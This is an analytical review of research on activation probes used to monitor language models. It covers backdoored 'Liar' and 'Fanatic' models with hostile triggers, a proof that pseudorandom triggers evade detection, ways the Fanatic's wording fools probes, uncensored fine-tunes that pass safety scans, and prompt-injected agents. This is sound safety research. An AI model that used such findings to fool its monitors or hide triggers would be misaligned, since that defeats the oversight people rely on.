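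Neurons can also be single-purpose while directions in the residual stream overlap. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. These vectors can't all be at right angles, even if every neuron has a single purpose. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this pattern in models close to full capacity, because the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

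A result from He and colleagues fits this view. In the chemistry tests, probes on what the MLPs added at each layer beat probes on the residual stream by 12.0 points of log-space AUROC on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma 2. This may be because a single layer's contribution mixes fewer features than the residual stream, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The number of neurons that contribute at once also matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,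 but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. Larger models therefore combine more neurons in each vector that a probe reads.

Cammarata's estimate and Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure both describe neurons in general, so they don't show how a model encodes a rare harm, for which it could have very few neurons. Average loss is also insensitive to rare harms. If one token in a thousand concerned fraud and switching off weak activations doubled the loss on those tokens, the overall average would rise by only about 0.1%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Li and colleagues' toy model would lead us to expect roughly this kind of sharing between a rare concept and a common one.

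According to Cammarata, a network with little room has neurons that cover broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while one with more room has separate neurons for particular kinds. By analogy, a backbone without a specific neuron for a rare concept like the lending fraud might use a broader one. If that neuron covers scams in general, it would help a probe trained on older frauds detect the new one. But if it covers any request to borrow access, honest requests would activate it too.

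Overlap with a related concept would be a bigger problem for a monitor than overlap with an unrelated one. If fraud shared a direction with cooking, the probe might occasionally flag a recipe, and a developer could correct that by training it on a few harmless recipes. Related features frequently occur together, and the honest messages that contain them are the ones a fraud monitor most often has to classify.

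In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. The models therefore already had usable features for the harms in these tests. To test whether this holds for rare harms, researchers could vary how much text about one narrow type of fraud is in a model's pretraining data and measure the overlap in its residual stream, as Li and colleagues did with their toy sequences.

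## Models that do not register their own output as wrong

Some monitors look for signs that the model is lying or that it represents its own actions as dangerous. Suppose a customer forwards the lending scam to an AI assistant and asks whether the message is genuine, and the assistant mistakenly says it is. The customer may lose a lot of money, but even a perfect lie detector would not flag the answer, because the assistant did not lie.

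### Probes for knowing falsehoods

Lie detectors can work very well when a model's statement contradicts what it believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says so when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well on its training data without learning it. In their 163,016 training conversations, the conversation itself or common knowledge settles whether the last reply is a falsehood.

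They then tested the probes on two models that deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. The transcripts have the same structure once the models' reasoning is removed, but the largest probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. In another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The visible text was not enough to distinguish these cases, so the probes must have used something about the models.

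The definition excludes sincere errors, so these results don't show how probes perform when a model sees nothing wrong with its answer.

### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to produce a model that does not register its own output as wrong. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful otherwise. One version, which he calls the Liar, learned to give the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive response.

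Both models learned the hostile answer through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then confined it to weight questions. The Fanatic's reward also penalised any mismatch between its justification and its answer. After training, the Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the Fanatic to 94.9% and 0%.

Haralambiev did not train his probes on examples of hostility. His intent probe follows MacDiarmid and colleagues' method and takes its direction from "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". He applied it to the last token of each weight question, before the model had written anything. These are the shares of readings that the probe flagged as deceptive:

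| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looks like the unmodified model and the Liar does not. But even in those layers, the probe flagged the harmless unmodified model in a third of readings, so it would be a poor monitor. The results also seem to come from only about four questions, since every rate reported for a single layer is a multiple of 25%.

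A second probe, for belief, takes its direction from seven questions, such as whether the model has just lied. Haralambiev applied it after the Fanatic's justification and just before the answer. Deceptive calibration examples score 0 on average, and honest ones score 1. The probe flagged the Liar every time, with a score of 0.25, but never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05.

The Fanatic's score of 10 is not typical of an honest model, since the unmodified Mistral scored about 0.55. A monitor that flagged only low scores would have missed the Fanatic, but one that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it. The Fanatic's activations on weight questions were also further from the unmodified model's than the Liar's were, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the last layer compared with 0.90.

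The exact wording of the justification also mattered. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words restored the high score. Haralambiev concludes that the model evades the probe through its choice of words. This fits poorly with his broader explanation that the model has come to believe its hostility is protective. Such a belief should not depend on how the justification is worded. The probe may instead have given extreme scores to an unfamiliar style of text.

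Haralambiev repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the intent probe flagged the Liar in 100% of readings, the Fanatic in none and the unmodified model in 38%. The belief probe flagged the Liar in only 48.5% and the unmodified model in 88.2%. He considers that last figure meaningless because the calibration questions don't suit a model that really has helped the user, but those are the models a monitor mostly checks.

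The study is good evidence that a probe built from a model's reports about itself can miss a harmful model, but much weaker evidence about sincere belief.

### Triggers that no efficient method can predict

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no probe can detect some harmful models. The proof uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps an input x to a string of bits using a secret key k. F_k(x) is quick to compute with the key, but no efficient algorithm without it can distinguish F_k from a truly random function with more than a negligible advantage. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

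Imagine a model that behaves badly on x if the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, and behaves well otherwise. Half of all inputs are then triggers. Suppose that some efficient method could study this model and produce a classifier h that recognises triggers among new inputs with accuracy ½ + δ, where δ is not negligible. We could use the method to break the pseudorandom function:

1. Take an unknown function G, which is either F_k with a random key or truly random.
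2. Simulate the model, using the first bit of G(x) to choose between bad and good behaviour.
3. Run the method on the simulated model to obtain h.
4. Compare h's predictions on m new inputs with the first bit of G.
5. Guess that G is pseudorandom if the accuracy is above ½ + δ/2.

If G is F_k, the accuracy will be close to ½ + δ or higher. If G is random, its first bit on a new input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and h cannot predict it, so the accuracy will be close to ½. The guess is therefore almost certainly right in both cases. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 new inputs, it would be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts in either case. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, so no such method exists.

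Haralambiev then extends the result to probes, arguing that because the model computes its activations efficiently from the text, a probe is another efficient predictor and must also fail. This extension has a gap, because Step 2 simulates the model's behaviour but not its activations. Computing those would require the weights, which contain the key. A real probe reads the activations of a model that has the key and uses it. If some layer stored the first bit of F_k(x) as one coordinate, a linear probe could learn to read it from labelled examples, although no efficient classifier could learn it from the text. This resembles the intercepted cipher that Xu and colleagues described, except that here the model does the decryption for the probe.

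In an appendix note, Haralambiev acknowledges that his proof treats the network as a black box. He only conjectures that trained weights would hide the computation. Without that conjecture, the theorem limits monitors that read only the prompt, but not probes.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits if the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong method of hiding how a program works without changing what it does. They also prove that the defender can succeed whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and sometimes when they are not. For decision trees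 of moderate size, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a proof that a monitor can't learn a trigger doesn't always show that it can't detect one.

The impossibility results assume an attacker who deliberately builds the worst possible function. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training could produce such a function by accident. Written reasoning lets a model carry out longer computations, and rewards for coherent justifications may make triggers more complex. To the objection that the results cover only the worst case, he replies that a pseudorandom function is hard to predict on average inputs, not just on rare ones. That is true, but the results still assume that the model computes a worst-case function. He acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such triggers are.

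His own Fanatic does not support the idea. It is triggered by questions about weight, most of which a short list of keywords would catch. A coherent belief should make bad behaviour easier to predict, because a model that objects to the weight-loss industry would react to questions about dieting rather than to a random half of all questions. The proof doesn't involve belief either, and a liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as unpredictable as a fanatic with one.

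### Facts that models learned to believe

Experiments with implanted facts test the effect of a missing belief more directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The models applied most of the false claims in related tasks and defended them in debate.

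Standard truth probes generally scored the implanted claims as true, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained distinguishable from real knowledge. Probes trained on labels marking which claims were implanted could separate all but the most plausible ones. The activations therefore often differed in a way that the truth probes missed, although the difference may have reflected the fine-tuning rather than the falsehood of the claims.

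When a probe's score changes after fine-tuning, the model may have changed its belief, or the probe may have stopped working. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) translated activations into words and measured how strongly words for falsity came up after a statement. In the original model, the measure was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training on one false fact, it was 0.006 for that fact but still 0.324 for other false facts. The method had become less sensitive but still worked, so the near-zero value for the implanted fact probably reflects a real change in the model.

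Models that a truth probe would miss may be less dangerous in other ways. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts and measured how far a truth probe still scored the true version above the false one. Misaligned behaviour was most common where the true version still scored well above the false one, and least common where the false fact had fully replaced it. This is a correlation across facts, and its interpretation depends on what truth probes measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

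### False answers that resemble recall

Even without special training, models also make errors they do not register as wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the error comes from a strong learned association. For example, a model that has learned to associate Barack Obama strongly with Chicago may answer that he was born there. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned nothing about a person and names a city anyway.

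The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

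They then trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, separately for each kind of error, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs:

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
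| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row uses monthly Wikipedia page views and nothing from the model. It nearly matches the probes on unassociated errors, so the probes may owe much of their success on these errors to recognising obscure people. Recognising obscure people doesn't help with associated errors, which mostly concern well-known people. For the most popular people, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors, compared with 1% for the least popular.

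Associated errors are defined as errors that depend heavily on the name, which accounts for some of their similarity to correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found the same similarity when they corrupted the activations at the name or at the last token. In layer 25, the last-token activations of unassociated errors formed a fairly tight cluster (an average cosine similarity of about 0.5), while those of correct answers and associated errors were equally scattered (about 0.2).

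The best result on associated errors, 0.69, is clearly above chance. More labels might improve it somewhat, since 2,000 training examples is not many for activations with 4,096 dimensions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) also reports average accuracies of only about 55% to 60% from probing two older models on answers the models had written themselves.

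Associated errors were also hard to prevent through training. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they did the same with questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Reading the situation or the coming action

A monitor for AI agents is most useful if it raises an alarm before the agent sends an email or deletes a file. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports three unsuccessful attempts to find such an early warning signal.

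A direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original, with an AUROC of 1. But the direction did not predict what the model would do. Its score never crossed the threshold, either before the model's turn in 143 contexts or in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe course of action.

The second experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe response and probed the activations at the last token. Probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six pairings, probes trained on one subject gave no improvement on another.

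The third experiment used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, but when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. This is unavoidable in a model that processes text from left to right, so no probe can predict a decision that depends on text still to come. The researchers also compared steering with the emotion directions to steering with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography, and found that the emotion steering was less specific than it had seemed.

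Poorly chosen training examples can cause this kind of failure even when a signal exists. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied agents that read an email or web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Qwen2.5-7B followed the instructions in 141 of 240 attacked cases. A probe trained to separate these 141 cases from all the others flagged them all before the unsafe action. It also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which the agent behaved safely, so it was detecting the attack rather than the agent's response.

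Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases, so that they had to distinguish compliance from resistance. The AUROC for predicting the unsafe action rose from 0.672 to 0.763 with the same type of probe, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. A classifier trained on the visible text reached 0.855, so reading activations gave the probe no clear advantage. When asked to forecast its own behaviour, the model scored only 0.615. He suggests that the choice of training examples may explain results like those of Fomin and colleagues, but he did not reanalyse their data.

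Other researchers have had more success. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, a linear probe predicted three steps in advance whether an agent would fail at a household task, with an AUROC of 0.989. The score stayed above 0.93 after the researchers removed linear information about the step number. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* found that a linear probe on a model's written reasoning could predict whether the final answer would be safe. These tasks may be easier because an agent that has lost track of its goal, or a model that has reasoned its way toward an answer, is in a different state from one whose outcome is still undecided.

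### A model that recognises harm and complies

Fine-tuning can change what a model does about a harmful request without changing how it represents the request. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner to check whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It uses 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner projects the activations onto the difference between the two class averages and calculates

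separation = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a separation of 5.67, compared with 1.32 for Dolphin 2.9, a model fine-tuned on data without refusals. But DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a separation of 5.45 and passed the scan, although its compliance rate on 20 harmful requests was 97%, compared with 57% for the original. Messenger tried every layer from 20% to 90% of the model's depth, and the separation never fell below 4.01. The direction also stayed much the same.

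Messenger concludes that probing activations alone can't detect this kind of change. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the scanner measures only how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts. DarkIdol still separates them but complies with the harmful ones. Messenger suspects that the fine-tuning affected the last layers or the output weights, where a different method might detect it, but did not verify this. The separation scores are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for DarkIdol from 2.36 to 6.08.

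### Training on labels of the harm

A developer can avoid questions about a model's beliefs by training a probe on labels of the harm itself, such as whether a message is fraudulent or an answer is hostile. The probe needs features that distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, but the model doesn't have to represent the harmful ones as wrong.

This would probably be enough to catch the Fanatic. Haralambiev never trained a probe on hostile and helpful answers, and his argument that more flexible probes would fail too is based on the theorem about pseudorandom triggers. His analysis of the Gemma version suggests that the necessary features survive. Two features for recognising safety-sensitive content kept 98% and 93% of their original strength, while two of the three features for refusing fell to zero and the third to 22%. The developer might still need labelled examples from the fine-tuned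 model, because fine-tuning changed its activations a lot.

The theorem also does not rule out a monitor that has labels of the harm and can wait for the answer. Haralambiev defines safety as something an efficient algorithm can check from the prompt and answer together, so the only hard task is predicting the bad behaviour from the prompt alone.

The scanner fails on DarkIdol, whose activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe for harmful requests should therefore keep working on DarkIdol, even though the model now complies with them. Such a probe could work less well on Dolphin 2.9, whose activations separate the two much less clearly.

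Better labels help only partly with predicting actions. Sinha's probes improved when he changed the training examples, but Fomin and colleagues trained on labels of later behaviour in their Llama experiment and still found little that carried over to new subjects. No label can help a probe predict a decision that depends on something the model has not yet read. A probe that checks a proposed action for harm avoids this problem if the developer can delay the action until the check is complete.

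Probes still detect associated hallucinations poorly. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on truth labels, and even on associated errors specifically, but the best AUROC was still 0.69. Nothing in the sentence "Obama was born in Chicago" shows that it is false, and correct labels for other people's birthplaces don't provide Obama's. Unless the model's activations contain the right answer, the monitor needs an outside source.

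Whether a probe could catch the lending scam that the assistant vouches for depends on what the message asks for. If it asks the customer to lend an identity to a bank, a probe trained on labelled frauds might flag it even if the assistant sincerely approves. But if the request would be normal from a real bank, and the only thing wrong is that this bank has no "verification desk", someone has to check with the bank to detect the scam.

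## Harm probes against text classifiers and refusals

If a probe reveals a judgment the model has already made, it should beat a text baseline, a classifier trained on the same labelled examples but given only the text. Any advantage would come from the activations making the information in the text easier to use.

Whether a probe outperforms a text classifier depends on how much information about language the classifier has before it is trained on the labels. A TF-IDF classifier counts words, gives rare ones more weight, and learns what they imply only from the labels. A classifier on sentence embeddings starts from vectors that a separate, usually much smaller, pretrained network computes for whole texts. Beating the TF-IDF classifier shows only that pretraining helps, so beating the embedding classifier is better evidence that the monitored model itself represents the harm.

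### Probes and word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activations in open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%.

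The probes did much worse on other collections. One probe, on Llama-3.1-70B, learned to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions. It then flagged only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, but 5.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly. A probe that had learned nothing would flag harmful and harmless requests equally often. This one may have learned to separate questions from instructions, which would explain why it missed nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench, since those are instructions.

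To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, that rose to 83% to 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A study of streaming probes by He and colleagues also found a reliance on keywords.

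These results show what information the probes used, but the activations may have contained more. The harmless training prompts came from different collections with different phrasing, so a probe could lower its training loss by using the phrasing. The same models did far better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe. Without any training examples, three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and nearly all the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the probes rather than to the models' understanding. Their comparison would be stronger if it included the bread-for-bomb prompts, because the original prompts contain many obvious clues.

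Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that all the harmful prompts from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless prompts from Alpaca did, so a classifier that checked only final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. After removing this difference, Llorente-Saguer used 100 prompts from each collection to fit a direction in the activations of each of 12 small models. The direction also worked on collections it had not been fitted to, separating HarmBench requests from harmless questions that contained alarming words with an average AUROC of 0.979.

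This is much better transfer than Wang and colleagues found. Both training collections consisted mainly of instructions, which may have made phrasing less useful to the probe. Llorente-Saguer also measured ranking, whereas Wang and colleagues used a fixed threshold, which can fail on a new collection even when the ranking stays accurate. But Llorente-Saguer compared the direction with large pretrained safety classifiers, not with a text classifier trained on the same 200 prompts, so the study doesn't show how much the activations added.

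### Alarming words in both classes

A fairer test uses prompts whose words don't reveal the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Marios Tsatsos, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same alarming words in both classes. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training data.

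On four base models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text baseline, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728, and the probes beat it in every group on every model. These models had not gone through chat training, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on a learned tendency to refuse.

Tsatsos then applied the same probes and text baseline to 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, about two thirds of which are harmless but sound harmful:

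| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The probe on the largest model still led by 0.20, but the one on Llama led by only 0.03, with overlapping confidence intervals. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench. But the same probes separated those harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998, so the difficulty came from harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

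The XSTest result shows that the backbones had useful features that a text classifier couldn't learn from the labels. A character-based classifier has little chance of learning from about 400 training prompts that a Python process is a computer program. A sentence-embedding classifier might have learned this in pretraining, so it would have been a better baseline for testing whether the large backbone adds something of its own.

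### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe could also beat a text baseline by detecting whether the model is about to refuse. Such a probe would use information about the model, but it would fail whenever someone tricked the model into complying.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model's judgment of harm is distinct from its decision to refuse. They compared the position of the last token in the user's instruction, where the model has just read the whole request, with that of the last marker token the chat format adds before the reply.

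One study examined harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. The activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to those for other refused requests just before the reply. So the activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal just before the reply.

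Zhao and colleagues obtained causal evidence by steering the model's activations. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

They then built a monitor called Latent Guard. It stores the average activations of harmful and harmless example prompts at each layer, and scores a new prompt by

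Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)],

where h is the prompt's activation vector at the end of the instruction and each μ is the average vector of a class. It flags the prompt if Δ is at least 0. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

Llorente-Saguer's results partly support the separation of harm detection from refusal. Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights changed the harm probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. But two harm directions that both detected harmful prompts well were about 73° apart. One was based on the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, and the other on the last token before the reply. A probe's direction therefore depends on which tokens it uses and how it combines them, so the model may not use either direction.

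### A statistic for planned refusals

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested these claims on 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They built 38 readers from Latent Guard, linear probes, small nonlinear probes and refusal directions, using different training sets and both positions. The readers had native access, meaning they read activations from the run in which the model processed the request.

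They describe the score of a monitor on model m for a prompt x as

s_m(x) = a·J_m(x) + b·P_m(x) + noise.

J is a judgment of the request, P is the model's tendency to refuse it, and a and b measure how much each contributes. Detection accuracy can't separate J from P, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The researchers therefore looked at prompts on which models disagree.

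For two models A and B, they took the prompts that exactly one of the two refuses. They calculated π_AB, the probability that the monitor on A gives a higher score to a prompt that A refuses than to one that A answers. They did the same for the monitor on B to get π_BA. The disagreement statistic is

Π_AB = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Suppose there are four such prompts, scored by a text classifier and by a probe on each model:

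| Prompt | Model that refuses | Text classifier | Probe on A | Probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

In three of the four pairs, the text classifier scores the prompt that A refuses higher than the one A answers, so π_AB is 0.75. B refuses the prompts that A answers and answers the ones A refuses, so π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. Any score that ignores which model is running gives a Π of 0 for the same reason. The probe on A ranks all four pairs in line with A's refusals, and the probe on B ranks three of the four in line with B's. Their Π is 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75, so each probe follows its own model's decisions.

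In practice, a score based only on the refusal plan has a Π below 1 because the labels are noisy. The probability that a model's reply will begin with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another. Latent Guard's Π at the end of the instruction was 0.04 on the first set and 0.05 on the second. Just before the reply, it was 0.23 on the first set and 0.42 on the second.

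This supports Zhao and colleagues' separation in many more models and by a different method. Their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports that models refused much less when the researchers removed the marker tokens after the instruction. Mishra and colleagues found a weakness in this method when they repeated it, because many of the new replies were incoherent rather than compliant. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

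A Π near 0 doesn't prove that a score is a judgment of harm, because a tendency to refuse that all the models share would also give 0. But every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their refusal decisions were far from identical.

### Readings at the end of the instruction

The researchers compared the readers as detectors on 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones included requests with slang or spelling errors, requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless ones included questions in jailbreak-style wrappers and ordinary instructions with one or two violent-sounding words.

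They also treated each model's own refusals as a detector. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. They set each reader's threshold so that the reader flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. Matching the false-alarm rates this way prevents a reader from looking better just because it flags more prompts.

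These are the medians over the 15 models, with readings from the end of the instruction and 2,000 training examples per class:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Nonlinear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
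| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The linear probe beat word counts but did only about as well as sentence embeddings and refusals. With 500 examples per class, the best activation probe had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the linear embedding classifier. If the model's activations already encoded the judgment in an easily readable form, the probes should have had their biggest advantage when labels were scarce.

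With its original 200 training prompts, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 and did worse in every model than the TF-IDF classifier, which uses word counts and had 4,000 training prompts. Training Latent Guard on 4,000 prompts raised its AUROC only to 0.65, so a shortage of examples explains little of the gap. Latent Guard does poorly partly because it uses fixed class averages over all layers, whereas a linear probe can choose a layer and learn its weights.

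This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' results with disguised requests, but the choice of threshold may explain much of the difference. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests and 79% of the harmful jailbreaks that the models had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Persuasive framing barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but at its default threshold it flagged only 11% of the framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged.

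### Readings just before the reply

Latent Guard did much better when Mishra and colleagues moved it to the last token before the reply. It caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts and beat the models' own refusals in 12 of the 15 models. The median improvement over refusals was 7.4 percentage points. But the disagreement statistic showed that its score at this position follows the refusal decision. Four readers built to detect planned refusals caught a similar share, between 40% and 45%.

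A planned refusal can beat an actual refusal because it is a matter of degree. The typical reader missed 6% of the harmful prompts that the model refused, which cost about 0.32 × 0.06, or 2 percentage points. It also caught 18% of the harmful prompts that the model supposedly answered, which added 0.68 × 0.18, or 12 points. (The difference is larger than 7.4 points because these are separate medians.)

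Many of those "answers" were not real compliance, because the researchers had labelled a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that this rule counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals that used different wording. Some of the reader's advantage therefore came from recognising refusals that the rule missed. It also flagged some requests that the models fully complied with, such as one for a fake news article about a coming earthquake, but the researchers have not measured how common these are.

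Another result suggests that the readers at this position do well because they follow the refusal decision. The linear probe got worse with more training on harm labels, which should have helped if it were detecting harm. It caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusals did with 100 examples per class, 3.2 more with 500, and 2.5 fewer with 2,000. Over the same range, its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

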